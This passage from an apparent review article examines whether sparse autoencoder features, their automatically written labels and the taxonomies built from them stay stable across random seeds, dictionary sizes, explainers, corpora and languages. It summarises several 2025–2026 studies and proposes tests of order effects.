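| Pham and colleagues | Three extra seed labels | ARI with the default run | 0.59, with 123 topics | Yes, the same one |
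| Blumer and colleagues | Order of 200 city names, five shuffles | ARI with the original categories | 0.50 to 0.65 | None reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Order of the texts, five random orders | ARI with the correct categories | Standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 | None reported |
| Brady and Islam | Nothing; one arbitrary order | None | 15 topics from 73 clusters | No |
| Bagal and colleagues | Nothing; ten runs per question | Theme churn | 0.765 in one prompt, 0.841 in batches, 0.104 with a stored taxonomy | Every run, but no shuffle |
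| Nakashima and colleagues | Nothing deliberately; five runs per model | Range of similarity to a human taxonomy, out of 100 | 5 to 22 points for TnT-LLM, 2 to 10 for CLIMB | Repeated runs, but no separate test of order |
| Chen and colleagues | Random seed, five runs | Themes shared between runs | 11 of 17 in at least four runs | No; the seed probably changed the order too |

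## Do retrained autoencoders find the same features?

The bills, complaints and city names in the previous section stayed the same from run to run. A neural network's features are less fixed, because retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new random seed changes part of its dictionary. These changes would affect the taxonomy even if the sorting procedure ignored the order of the features. They are as arbitrary as path dependence in the sorting, but they arise earlier, before the features are labeled.

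### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. The numbering of features is arbitrary, so they first had to match the features of one SAE to those of another.

Paulo and Belrose measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what the feature adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least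 0.7 in each.

By this rule, two dictionaries of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features from the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%.

The exact threshold does not matter much, because most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar. More features match under a looser rule, however. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, also counted a feature as shared if its two pairings agreed on a partner, however weak the similarity. More than 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature Pythia dictionary still failed this test.

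Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. The trend suggested that this share would level off above zero.

Many of the unmatched features have good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. All three unmatched features of this kind that Paulo and Belrose print concern legal text, so a taxonomy of the first dictionary might have a larger Law category than a taxonomy of the second. But they picked examples with a good label in one dictionary and a poor one in the other, so these three may not be typical.

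The SAEs in these comparisons all saw their training data in the same order, so the results don't measure any effect of that order, which would be a different kind of order effect. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, also kept the data order fixed and note that this probably makes features easier to match.

### Which features come back

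A comparison of two dictionaries shows how many features recur, but gives only one yes or no for each feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each one comes back. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature i in a reference SAE, they calculated

reappearance rate = X_i / 95

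where X_i is the number of other SAEs that contain a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of feature i. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95%, which means that it reappeared in 91 or more of the 95 other SAEs. They called it unstable if it reappeared in four or fewer.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and that the average rate was about 75%. That average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two figures come from different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and didn't require the encoder directions to match.

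The stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers compared removing stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token.

The two kinds of feature also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. These figures cover only features with reasonably accurate labels, of which 1,020 were unstable and 6,547 stable, so about 400 unstable and 740 stable features had "substring" in their labels. If someone sorted these features by form, about 35% of a category for word fragments would be unstable, compared with about 2% of one for phrases.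 This estimate leaves out features with intermediate rates, but it suggests that retraining would replace far more of some categories than of others.

A feature can get a good label without being reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, some features still got high-scoring labels, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A taxonomy of these features could look sensible even though almost none of them would reappear after retraining.

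Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that SAEs learn the same features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. SAEs trained on 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B reconstructed its activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on 500 million. But by a rule like Paulo and Belrose's, only 29% of the features matched for one type of SAE and 47% for another. More training helped in Gerasimov and colleagues' setup, where the share of unstable features fell before levelling off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

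A single dictionary is enough to make an informed guess about which features would return after retraining. Lim and colleagues measured how close each feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions came back more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable because every run would have to find them. Given one stable and one unstable feature at random, this measure ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with only 61% for how often a feature was active.

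### Could categories agree when features don't?

Two SAEs can describe the same part of a network's activity with different features. Suppose that one run learns three features with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

and another run learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Each set consists of three directions at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so all six count as unmatched at a threshold of 0.7.

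Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs consists of individual features changing while the subspace they occupy (the set of directions that can be made by combining them) stays largely the same. They found that the main directions along which one SAE's unstable features varied accounted for other SAEs' unstable features almost as well as for its own.

They also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. Newly trained SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself.

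If the same thing happened within a subject, the categories could stay the same even though the features changed. One dictionary might have one feature for drug doses and another for names of antibiotics. A second might divide the same material into drugs in hospital notes and drugs in research papers. A taxonomy by subject would put all four features under Medicine, even if none of them matched. A taxonomy by form could put drug doses under Numbers and antibiotic names under Words, but the second dictionary's features would fit neither category.

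The subspace result doesn't establish that this happens. It concerns one subspace for all the unstable features together, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions. That is far too large to correspond to a category such as Medicine, and a feature could stay inside it while its meaning changed from medicine to law. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

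None of the studies discussed here sorted the features of dictionaries from different seeds into categories and compared the results, and no such comparison seems to have been published. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two partitions of the same items, so it can't be applied directly to two dictionaries with different features. Restricting it to matched features would leave out the unmatched ones, which are the most in doubt. A researcher could instead use each dictionary to assign every token in a sample of text to the category of its most active feature, then compare the two partitions of the tokens.

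Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether matched features that had the same effect on a vision model also kept their names. The names came from annotations of objects in the images, which covered too few features to answer the question.

### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

The size of the dictionary also affects which features a taxonomy has to cover. A larger SAE may have several specific features where a smaller SAE has a single general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a feature for names of antibiotics might split into separate features for penicillins and tetracyclines.

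If all the new features stay in Medicine, the category gains members but keeps its boundaries. But a growing-list pipeline that processes twenty antibiotic labels may well create a separate category for them. A feature can also split across subject categories. For example, a feature for quantities with units might become one for drug doses and another for amounts in recipes.

Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of matched features fell as the dictionary grew. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because an SAE with more features than it needs can represent one real feature in several equally good ways, and different runs can learn different ones. On artificial data with 80 known features, SAEs with 160 features recovered the known ones well, with an average cosine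 of 0.95, but the average cosine between two runs was only 0.77. Both averages were lower when the dictionary was too small. With 80 learned features for 800 known ones, recovery averaged 0.75 and similarity between runs averaged 0.60.

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the job of a general one. Paulo and Belrose mention an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". Suppose that the network represents "lion" as S + M, where S is the direction for starting with L and M is the direction for the rest of the word's meaning. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The SAE can reconstruct "lion" exactly in either of two ways:

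| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "lion" feature | M | S + M, scaled to length 1 |
| Features active on "lion" | Both, each with strength 1 | Only "lion", with strength 1.41 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| "Starts with L" feature on "lamp" | Active | Active |
| "Starts with L" feature on "lion" | Active | Silent |

SAE training favours absorption because it rewards using few features and keeping their activations small. Absorption makes the general feature's label misleading: "words starting with L" fits almost every text that activates the feature, but the feature is not active on "lion", one of the most obvious examples. The "lion" feature now carries information about spelling as well as animals, which makes it harder to place in a taxonomy.

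With another seed, the general feature might miss "lamp" instead of "lion". EleutherAI's blog post proposed that seeds might disagree partly because they produce different absorptions with similar training losses. The later paper found no evidence of absorption in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, but the available test was not designed for the part of the network they studied.

Absorption also exposes a weakness in matching features by decoder direction alone. The two runs' "starts with L" features would have identical directions but would be active on different words. To test whether matched features have the same effect, Li removed each one from an image model and compared the changes in the model's output. The two changes were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The pairs tested included every sampled feature that was active and influential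 enough to test, even if its match was weak.

The problem may be smaller for strong matches in language models. When Lim and colleagues looked only at stable features, the median correlation between activations was 0.90, so the matched features were mostly active on the same tokens.

### Does a model have one correct set of features?

Some researchers hope that SAEs will find a model's canonical features, which Song and colleagues define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find such features. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize part of their evidence: features change with the size of the dictionary and can be merged across dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose cite another part of it, that a second SAE (a "meta-SAE") broke the features of the first into more specific ones. If Leask and colleagues are right, the features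 aren't atomic, and no dictionary size is the natural one to use.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a universal list of the features the model uses. They compare finding features to cutting a space into categories, which people can then divide further. On this view, sorting features into a taxonomy continues the division that the SAE began.

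Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on every feature is hard to achieve, but think that researchers give up on consistency too easily. They want papers to report it alongside how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations and how few features it uses. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries A and B with n features each, it is

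PW-MCC = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(a_i, b_j)|

The sum is over the n pairs in a one-to-one pairing, and the maximum is over all such pairings. With more than two runs, the score is the average over every pair of runs. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, scale and sign of their features.

The score averages similarities instead of counting matches, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's percentages. A score of 0.75 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.75, so all of them pass a threshold of 0.7. It could also mean that half the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.5, so only half pass.

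#### Conflicting results for two designs

Much of the disagreement concerns TopK SAEs, which keep the k strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. The older ReLU design has no fixed limit, but training penalizes the total activation. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds, even when the two designs used similar numbers of features per token. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent.

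| Study | Model | Measure of agreement | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Share of features that were stable | 81% | 52% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Share matched between 50 million and 500 million training tokens | 47% | 29% (BatchTopK, a variant) |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |

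The choice of settings may explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the two designs may not have used the same number of features or reconstructed equally well. In the GPT-2 comparison, the two SAEs had similar numbers of active features (62 and 64), but the ReLU SAE, which was more stable, explained only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

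Rarely active features are another likely cause of the low ReLU score. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many of them, including some that were never active, and they pulled the average down. Such features hardly matter to a taxonomy, because an explainer can't label a feature without texts that activate it. The score may therefore exaggerate how much a taxonomy would change.

Consistency also depends heavily on k, so a claim that TopK SAEs are or aren't consistent means little without its value. In Lim and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, 64% of features were stable across three seeds with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Song and colleagues got their best result on Pythia-160M with k = 20, the lowest value they tried.

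Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. If each activation is a sum of k features, and two SAEs reconstruct enough varied data perfectly and recover the right strengths, their dictionaries must be the same apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so they treat the SAEs' scores on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as proof that the features are true.

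They tested the argument on artificial data with 16 known features, which TopK SAEs recovered almost perfectly. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried much larger problems in *Beyond SAEs*. With 3,072 known features, the average cosine between the learned and true features was 0.98 for TopK. With 12,288, it was 0.18 for TopK and 0.37 for ReLU. Choi and colleagues suggest that differences like these could explain why earlier studies on artificial data disagreed. Nobody knows which setting is most like a real language model.

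#### What consistency would settle

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Song and colleagues accept that single runs are useful for exploration, but argue that a useful decomposition is more useful if it can be reproduced. They also warn that a consistent dictionary can still support plausible but false explanations.

A PW-MCC of 1 would show that one training recipe always leads to the same features, but it would not answer all of Leask and colleagues' objections. An SAE with 16,000 features and another with 65,000 could each learn the same dictionary every time they are retrained and still divide the model's activity differently from each other. Reporting consistency would show whether a taxonomy depends on the seed, but not whether it depends on the dictionary size.

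Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a reliable average. Many people who build taxonomies, however, download a published dictionary instead of training their own. Comparing published dictionaries can be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it started from the same random seed, so features that match across its layers may owe some of their similarity to that seed.

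### Training SAEs to be more consistent

An ordinary SAE has no reason to put any feature first. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, changed the training so that position matters. Their loss is

loss = Σ p(m) × (reconstruction error using only the first m features)

where p(m) is the weight given to each cut-off m. The first feature contributes to every term, while the last contributes only when the whole dictionary is in use. Training therefore pushes the most widely useful features to the front. The method extends Matryoshka SAEs, which use only a few cut-offs and so leave the order within each group open.

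To help a taxonomy, the method has to make the SAE learn the same features in each run. Fixing the order of the features adds little, because matching already handles dictionaries that contain the same features in different orders. On artificial data with 100 known features, the method made the learned features somewhat more consistent, with an average similarity between runs of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary SAE.

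The results on language models were mixed. With dictionaries of 4,096 features for Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAEs had more consistent early features than the Matryoshka SAEs. But their advantage over one of the two Matryoshka versions disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and over the whole dictionary they were less consistent than both. On Pythia-70M, one Matryoshka version was more consistent than the ordered SAEs throughout.

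This could still suit a taxonomy that sorts only the most important features. It would also give a growing-list pipeline a less arbitrary order for reading features, since those most likely to recur would come first.

An SAE's encoder estimates in a single step how strongly each feature is active, and these estimates are often poor. Choi and colleagues' method instead searches for the best strengths for each input before it updates the dictionary. They report that, across four settings with vision and language models, the resulting dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average for six SAE designs.

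Combining several dictionaries may be the most direct way to make a taxonomy that survives retraining. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, an SAE built from these features reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. However, the extra training made some of its features less reproducible, which suggests that rarely recurring features can still be useful. Keeping only the most reproducible features would also shrink some categories more than others, and the category for word fragments would probably lose the most.

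## How stable are the labels of individual features?

Labelling the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) features twice can produce different labels. Most taxonomies sort features by their labels, so a new label can move a feature to another category even if the sorting itself is perfectly repeatable.

### Large changes in scores

To find out how much the details of labelling matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled the same features repeatedly and changed one part of the process at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with roughly 160 to 270 features in each experiment. They varied:

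- the corpus, which was the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning which ten texts the explainer saw out of the 100 in the Pile that activated the feature most strongly, with five random draws per feature
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini, with the same ten texts for both
- the wording, using three paraphrases of each finished label.

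Gemini Flash then scored every label in four ways:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts from the label how strongly the feature will respond, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: the scorer picks out the texts that activate the feature, and 0.5 is chance.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature, and 0.5 is again chance.
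- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the score is high if the strongest activations fall on texts that clearly do.

The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each feature's score varies across draws of the texts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. If the standard deviation across draws is also 0.3, the ICC is 0.5. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score on one draw is almost no help in predicting its score on the next. Estimates of the ICC can fall slightly below 0.

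The table gives the ICC for each change, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. The last column shows how similar the labels were, measured by the average cosine between their embeddings.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.82 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.89, 0.88 |
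| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 | 0.85, 0.84 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.95 |

Simulation scores had essentially no reliability across draws. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random selections would. Across paraphrases, the overlap was 28 times chance for Pythia and 44 times chance for Apertus. Gemini both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have raised the agreement. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC was 0.80 for simulation but only 0.46 for purity.

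Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code. But simulation scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, both general collections of text.

Part of the instability across draws affected all the features together. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two different models are unlikely to follow the same pattern by chance, so something about the draws probably shifted all the scores at once. For example, the program may have picked the same positions from each feature's list of 100 texts. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing this shared shift would raise the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which would still leave most features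 without a dependable score.

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly asked whether these scores can show that one SAE design is better than another. They concluded that the four choices together caused more of the variation than the design did. For simulation on Pythia, draws accounted for 59% of the variance according to the main text and 50% according to the appendix, while the design accounted for less than 7% in both. They recommend repeating any evaluation over several draws and reporting how stable the scores are.

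### Similar labels can belong in different categories

A taxonomy depends on the labels, not their scores, and the two can change separately, so an unstable score is not evidence of an unstable label. One Pythia feature responds to algebra, and all five draws gave it nearly the same label. Van der Ben and colleagues print three of the five in identical words, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Differences in the label can't explain that spread, which the researchers attribute to the texts used for scoring.

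A feature's label can also change while its score stays fairly stable. Another Pythia feature got a label about bacterial species when the explainer was given texts from the Pile, and one about computer viruses when it was given code. The labels' simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79. A taxonomy by subject might put the first label under Medicine and the second under Code.

The high average similarities in the table may not mean that the labels are stable, because van der Ben and colleagues don't report how similar the labels of unrelated features are. Some of their examples suggest that labels with different meanings can easily have a cosine above 0.8. One Apertus feature got a different label from each of the four corpora: titles and headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice, and assembly code. The average cosine of these labels was 0.81, close to the average of 0.82 for all features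 across corpora. Labels from different draws were somewhat more alike, with average cosines of 0.88 to 0.89. But a Pythia feature with an average of 0.88 had labels ranging from sections of academic papers to technical questions on forums.

Even labels that really are close in meaning can end up in different categories. Suppose that the explainer labels a feature twice, from different texts, and writes:

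- "numbers before the units in drug doses"
- "units after the numbers in drug doses"

The two labels share almost all their words, and their embeddings would probably be very close. Both would go under Medicine in a taxonomy by subject, but in a taxonomy by form the first would go under Numbers and the second under Words. The same small change in a label can therefore move a feature in one taxonomy but not in another.

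A more direct test would assign each version of a label to a fixed list of categories and count how often the category changes. If four of a feature's five labels went to Medicine and one to Law, 6 of the 10 pairs of labels would share a category. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't do this. They also don't report giving the explainer the same prompt twice, so some of the differences between draws may be run-to-run noise.

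### Resampling the evidence behind a label

For image models, a statistical method called the bootstrap can measure how firmly the evidence supports a label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to programs that choose a neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts. Such a program shows the network a set of probing images and picks the concept that best matches the neuron's activity. The bootstrap works as follows:

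1. Draw a new set of the same size from the probing images, at random and with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the program on the new set and record the winning concept.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to a candidate set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

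If "dog" won 70 runs, "fur" 20, "cat" 6 and four other concepts one each, the candidate set would be dog, fur and cat.

Yan and colleagues tried this on three image models with two labelling programs. Network Dissection uses images in which people have marked where each concept appears, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model that relates images to text.

| Image model | Network Dissection: runs won by the top concept | Network Dissection: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top concept | CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed to cover 90% of runs |
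|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

These figures are averages over neurons. The same program could be very stable on one model and very unstable on another. With Network Dissection, the top concept was chosen in more than nine runs in ten on ViT-B/16 but in fewer than three in ten on ConvNeXt-Base. In both cases, a single run would have given each neuron one confident-looking label.

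#### The coverage guarantee

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the candidate set S contains the desired concept c*. They assume that c* is on the list and that its true match with the neuron beats every other concept's by at least some gap Δ. If K is the number of runs, k the number won by concepts in S, and p the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept, then

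P(c* is in S) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), summed from i = 0 to K − k − 1

The right-hand side is the probability of at most K − k − 1 errors in K independent runs. In the example with dog, fur and cat, K is 100 and k is 96, so the sum covers zero to three errors. The guarantee is 98% if p is 1%, but only 26% if p is 5%. It also shrinks as the set grows. Adding a concept can't make the set less likely to contain the right one, so the guarantee is lower than it needs to be.

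The guarantee is hard to use in practice because p depends on the unknown gap Δ. For a match measured by plain accuracy, their results give

p = 2 × (number of concepts) × exp(−nΔ²/2)

where n is the number of images. With 1,198 concepts and 10,000 images, p is about 0.9% if the gap is five percentage points and about 80% if it is four.

The proof also treats the runs as independent, but they all resample the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, most of the runs could make the same mistake. The counts measure how much a label depends on which of the available images the program happens to use, not whether the whole collection is biased.

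#### Using the bootstrap on written labels

An explainer for a language model writes labels as free text, so counting how often each label comes up requires deciding when two labels mean the same thing. One solution is to count categories instead, by resampling the texts shown to the explainer, generating a new label each time, and assigning that label to a category in a fixed taxonomy. A feature assigned to Medicine in 98 of 100 runs has a much more stable category than one assigned there in 55.

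Yan and colleagues could reuse the stored activations, so 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time in one of their tests, but an explainer would have to write a new label for every resample. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated cost per label, labelling 16,384 features 100 times each would cost about $330, not including assigning the labels to categories.

### Other explainers and other prompts

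*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared explainers and prompts by how well the resulting labels fitted the features. Three of its scores matter here, each with a best possible value of 1. Clarity is high if texts written to fit the label activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do. Responsiveness is high if existing texts that express the label activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't. Purity is defined much as above. The table shows averages for a sample of 1,000 features from an SAE with about 16,000.

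| Part changed | Version | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| | 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Texts shown for each feature | 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | 50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
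| How the prompt shows activations | Brackets around tokens | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| | List of tokens and strengths | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A very small explainer wrote much worse labels, while the changes to the prompt made only modest differences. The explainers tested are old by late 2026, so current ones may differ less. Labels also fitted less well in a larger dictionary, with average clarity of 0.46 for an SAE with about 65,000 features, compared with 0.57 for the smaller one. Puri and colleagues suggest that finer features are harder to describe precisely. If so, building a taxonomy of a larger dictionary involves sorting labels that are both more numerous and less accurate.

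These averages measure the quality of labels, not agreement between explainers, and they don't show individual errors that could put a feature in the wrong category. One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt", which would fit better under Clothing than under Idioms.

The explainer's instructions may affect the kind of label it writes as well as the label's quality. Puri and colleagues told the explainer to focus on the highlighted tokens and to ignore the wider sentence unless absolutely necessary. This seems likely to favour labels about words over labels about subjects, and so to favour a taxonomy based on form. Puri and colleagues didn't test this instruction separately. If it does have this effect, it would bias every label in the same direction, and repeating the labelling with new texts wouldn't reveal the bias.

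#### Three explainers on one dictionary

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a tool for checking labels, and collected three labels for each of 16,384 features from the language model Gemma-2-9B. The explainers were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. DECODE splits each label into phrases and clusters phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. If E is the number of explainers with a phrase in a cluster, and W is the total weight of the cluster's phrases, then

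cluster score = W × (E − 1) / 2

consensus = (sum of the cluster scores) / 3

Suppose the three labels for a feature are "drug doses in milligrams", "medication dosages" and "numbers followed by units". If the first two form one cluster, that cluster scores 2 × 1/2 = 1. The third label is alone and scores 0, so the consensus is 1/3. The consensus is 1 only if every phrase belongs to a cluster that contains phrases from all three explainers.

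Kim and colleagues don't report the average consensus in their main text, so their results don't show how often the explainers agreed. The explainers also had different inputs. Llama received 20 texts with activations ranging from weak to strong, while the other two sets of labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, which had used other settings. Van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of two explainers is better controlled because both received the same texts.

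Three interpretability experts used DECODE to judge some of the features, and a program extended their judgments to the rest. By this estimate, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels, depending on the expert, and another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern to describe. If that is roughly right, nearly half the features in the dictionary have no pattern to keep their labels stable, and their places in a taxonomy may depend on which texts the explainer happened to see.

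However, the program extended the judgments poorly. On a reference set that one of the researchers prepared with a language model's help, it scored 0.23 to 0.29 out of 1, while the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65. The experts differed most over whether an inadequate label had missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a contextual one, such as a topic. The final counts for missed surface patterns were 70, 1,187 and 820. Telling the two kinds of pattern apart is close to choosing between sorting by form and sorting by subject, and it seems to be hard even for people who work on these features.

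The order in which people see the evidence may matter too. One expert usually read the explainers' shared phrases before the texts, and later reversed three judgments. For one feature, the expert had looked for the idea "missing", found few matches and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues describe this as anchoring. They didn't see it in the other two experts, who read the texts first, but a comparison of three experts is weak evidence.

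### Other languages and scripts

A label can also stay the same but fail to describe what the feature does in a new setting. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without changing a word.

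Karne selected features of the language model Gemma-3-27B that had labels about meaning and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The features were inactive on Serbian sentences up to four times as often as on English paraphrases, and on Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on Serbian in Latin script. The gap was larger in later layers.

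Some of the fourfold difference comes from how the features were selected. They had to be active on the original English sentence, so they were likely to be active on a rewording of it too. Karne therefore treats the measured gap between languages as an upper limit. The selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, because neither played a part in it. The test also checked only the last token of each sentence, and a feature that was inactive there may have been active earlier.

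Karne didn't relabel the features after showing an explainer the Serbian texts, so the results don't show whether the labels would change. But they suggest that a category can be narrower than its name. A feature labelled "names of medicines" would go under Medicine even if it responded mainly to names in the languages that were common in the model's training data. Two explainers that worked from English texts could give the same label and leave out the same restriction.

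### Shuffling the examples in the prompt

No published study seems to have compared the labels an explainer gives when it sees the same texts in different orders. Van der Ben and colleagues varied which texts the explainer saw from draw to draw, and Puri and colleagues varied how many it saw and how the prompt marked them, so neither result isolates the effect of order.

To test whether the order of the texts affects a feature's label, a researcher could choose ten texts for each feature and have the model label the feature several times with the texts in one fixed order and several times in shuffled orders. The researcher would then sort all the labels into one set of categories. Order has an effect if the category changes more often between orders than between identical prompts.

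The best place to look for order effects would be features with one text unlike the rest, such as the drug-dose feature that also responds to "500 g of flour". An explainer that reads the flour text first might write "quantities with units", while one that reads it last might treat it as an exception and write "drug doses". People showed a similar effect in the number game.

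## What published feature taxonomies fixed and what they tested

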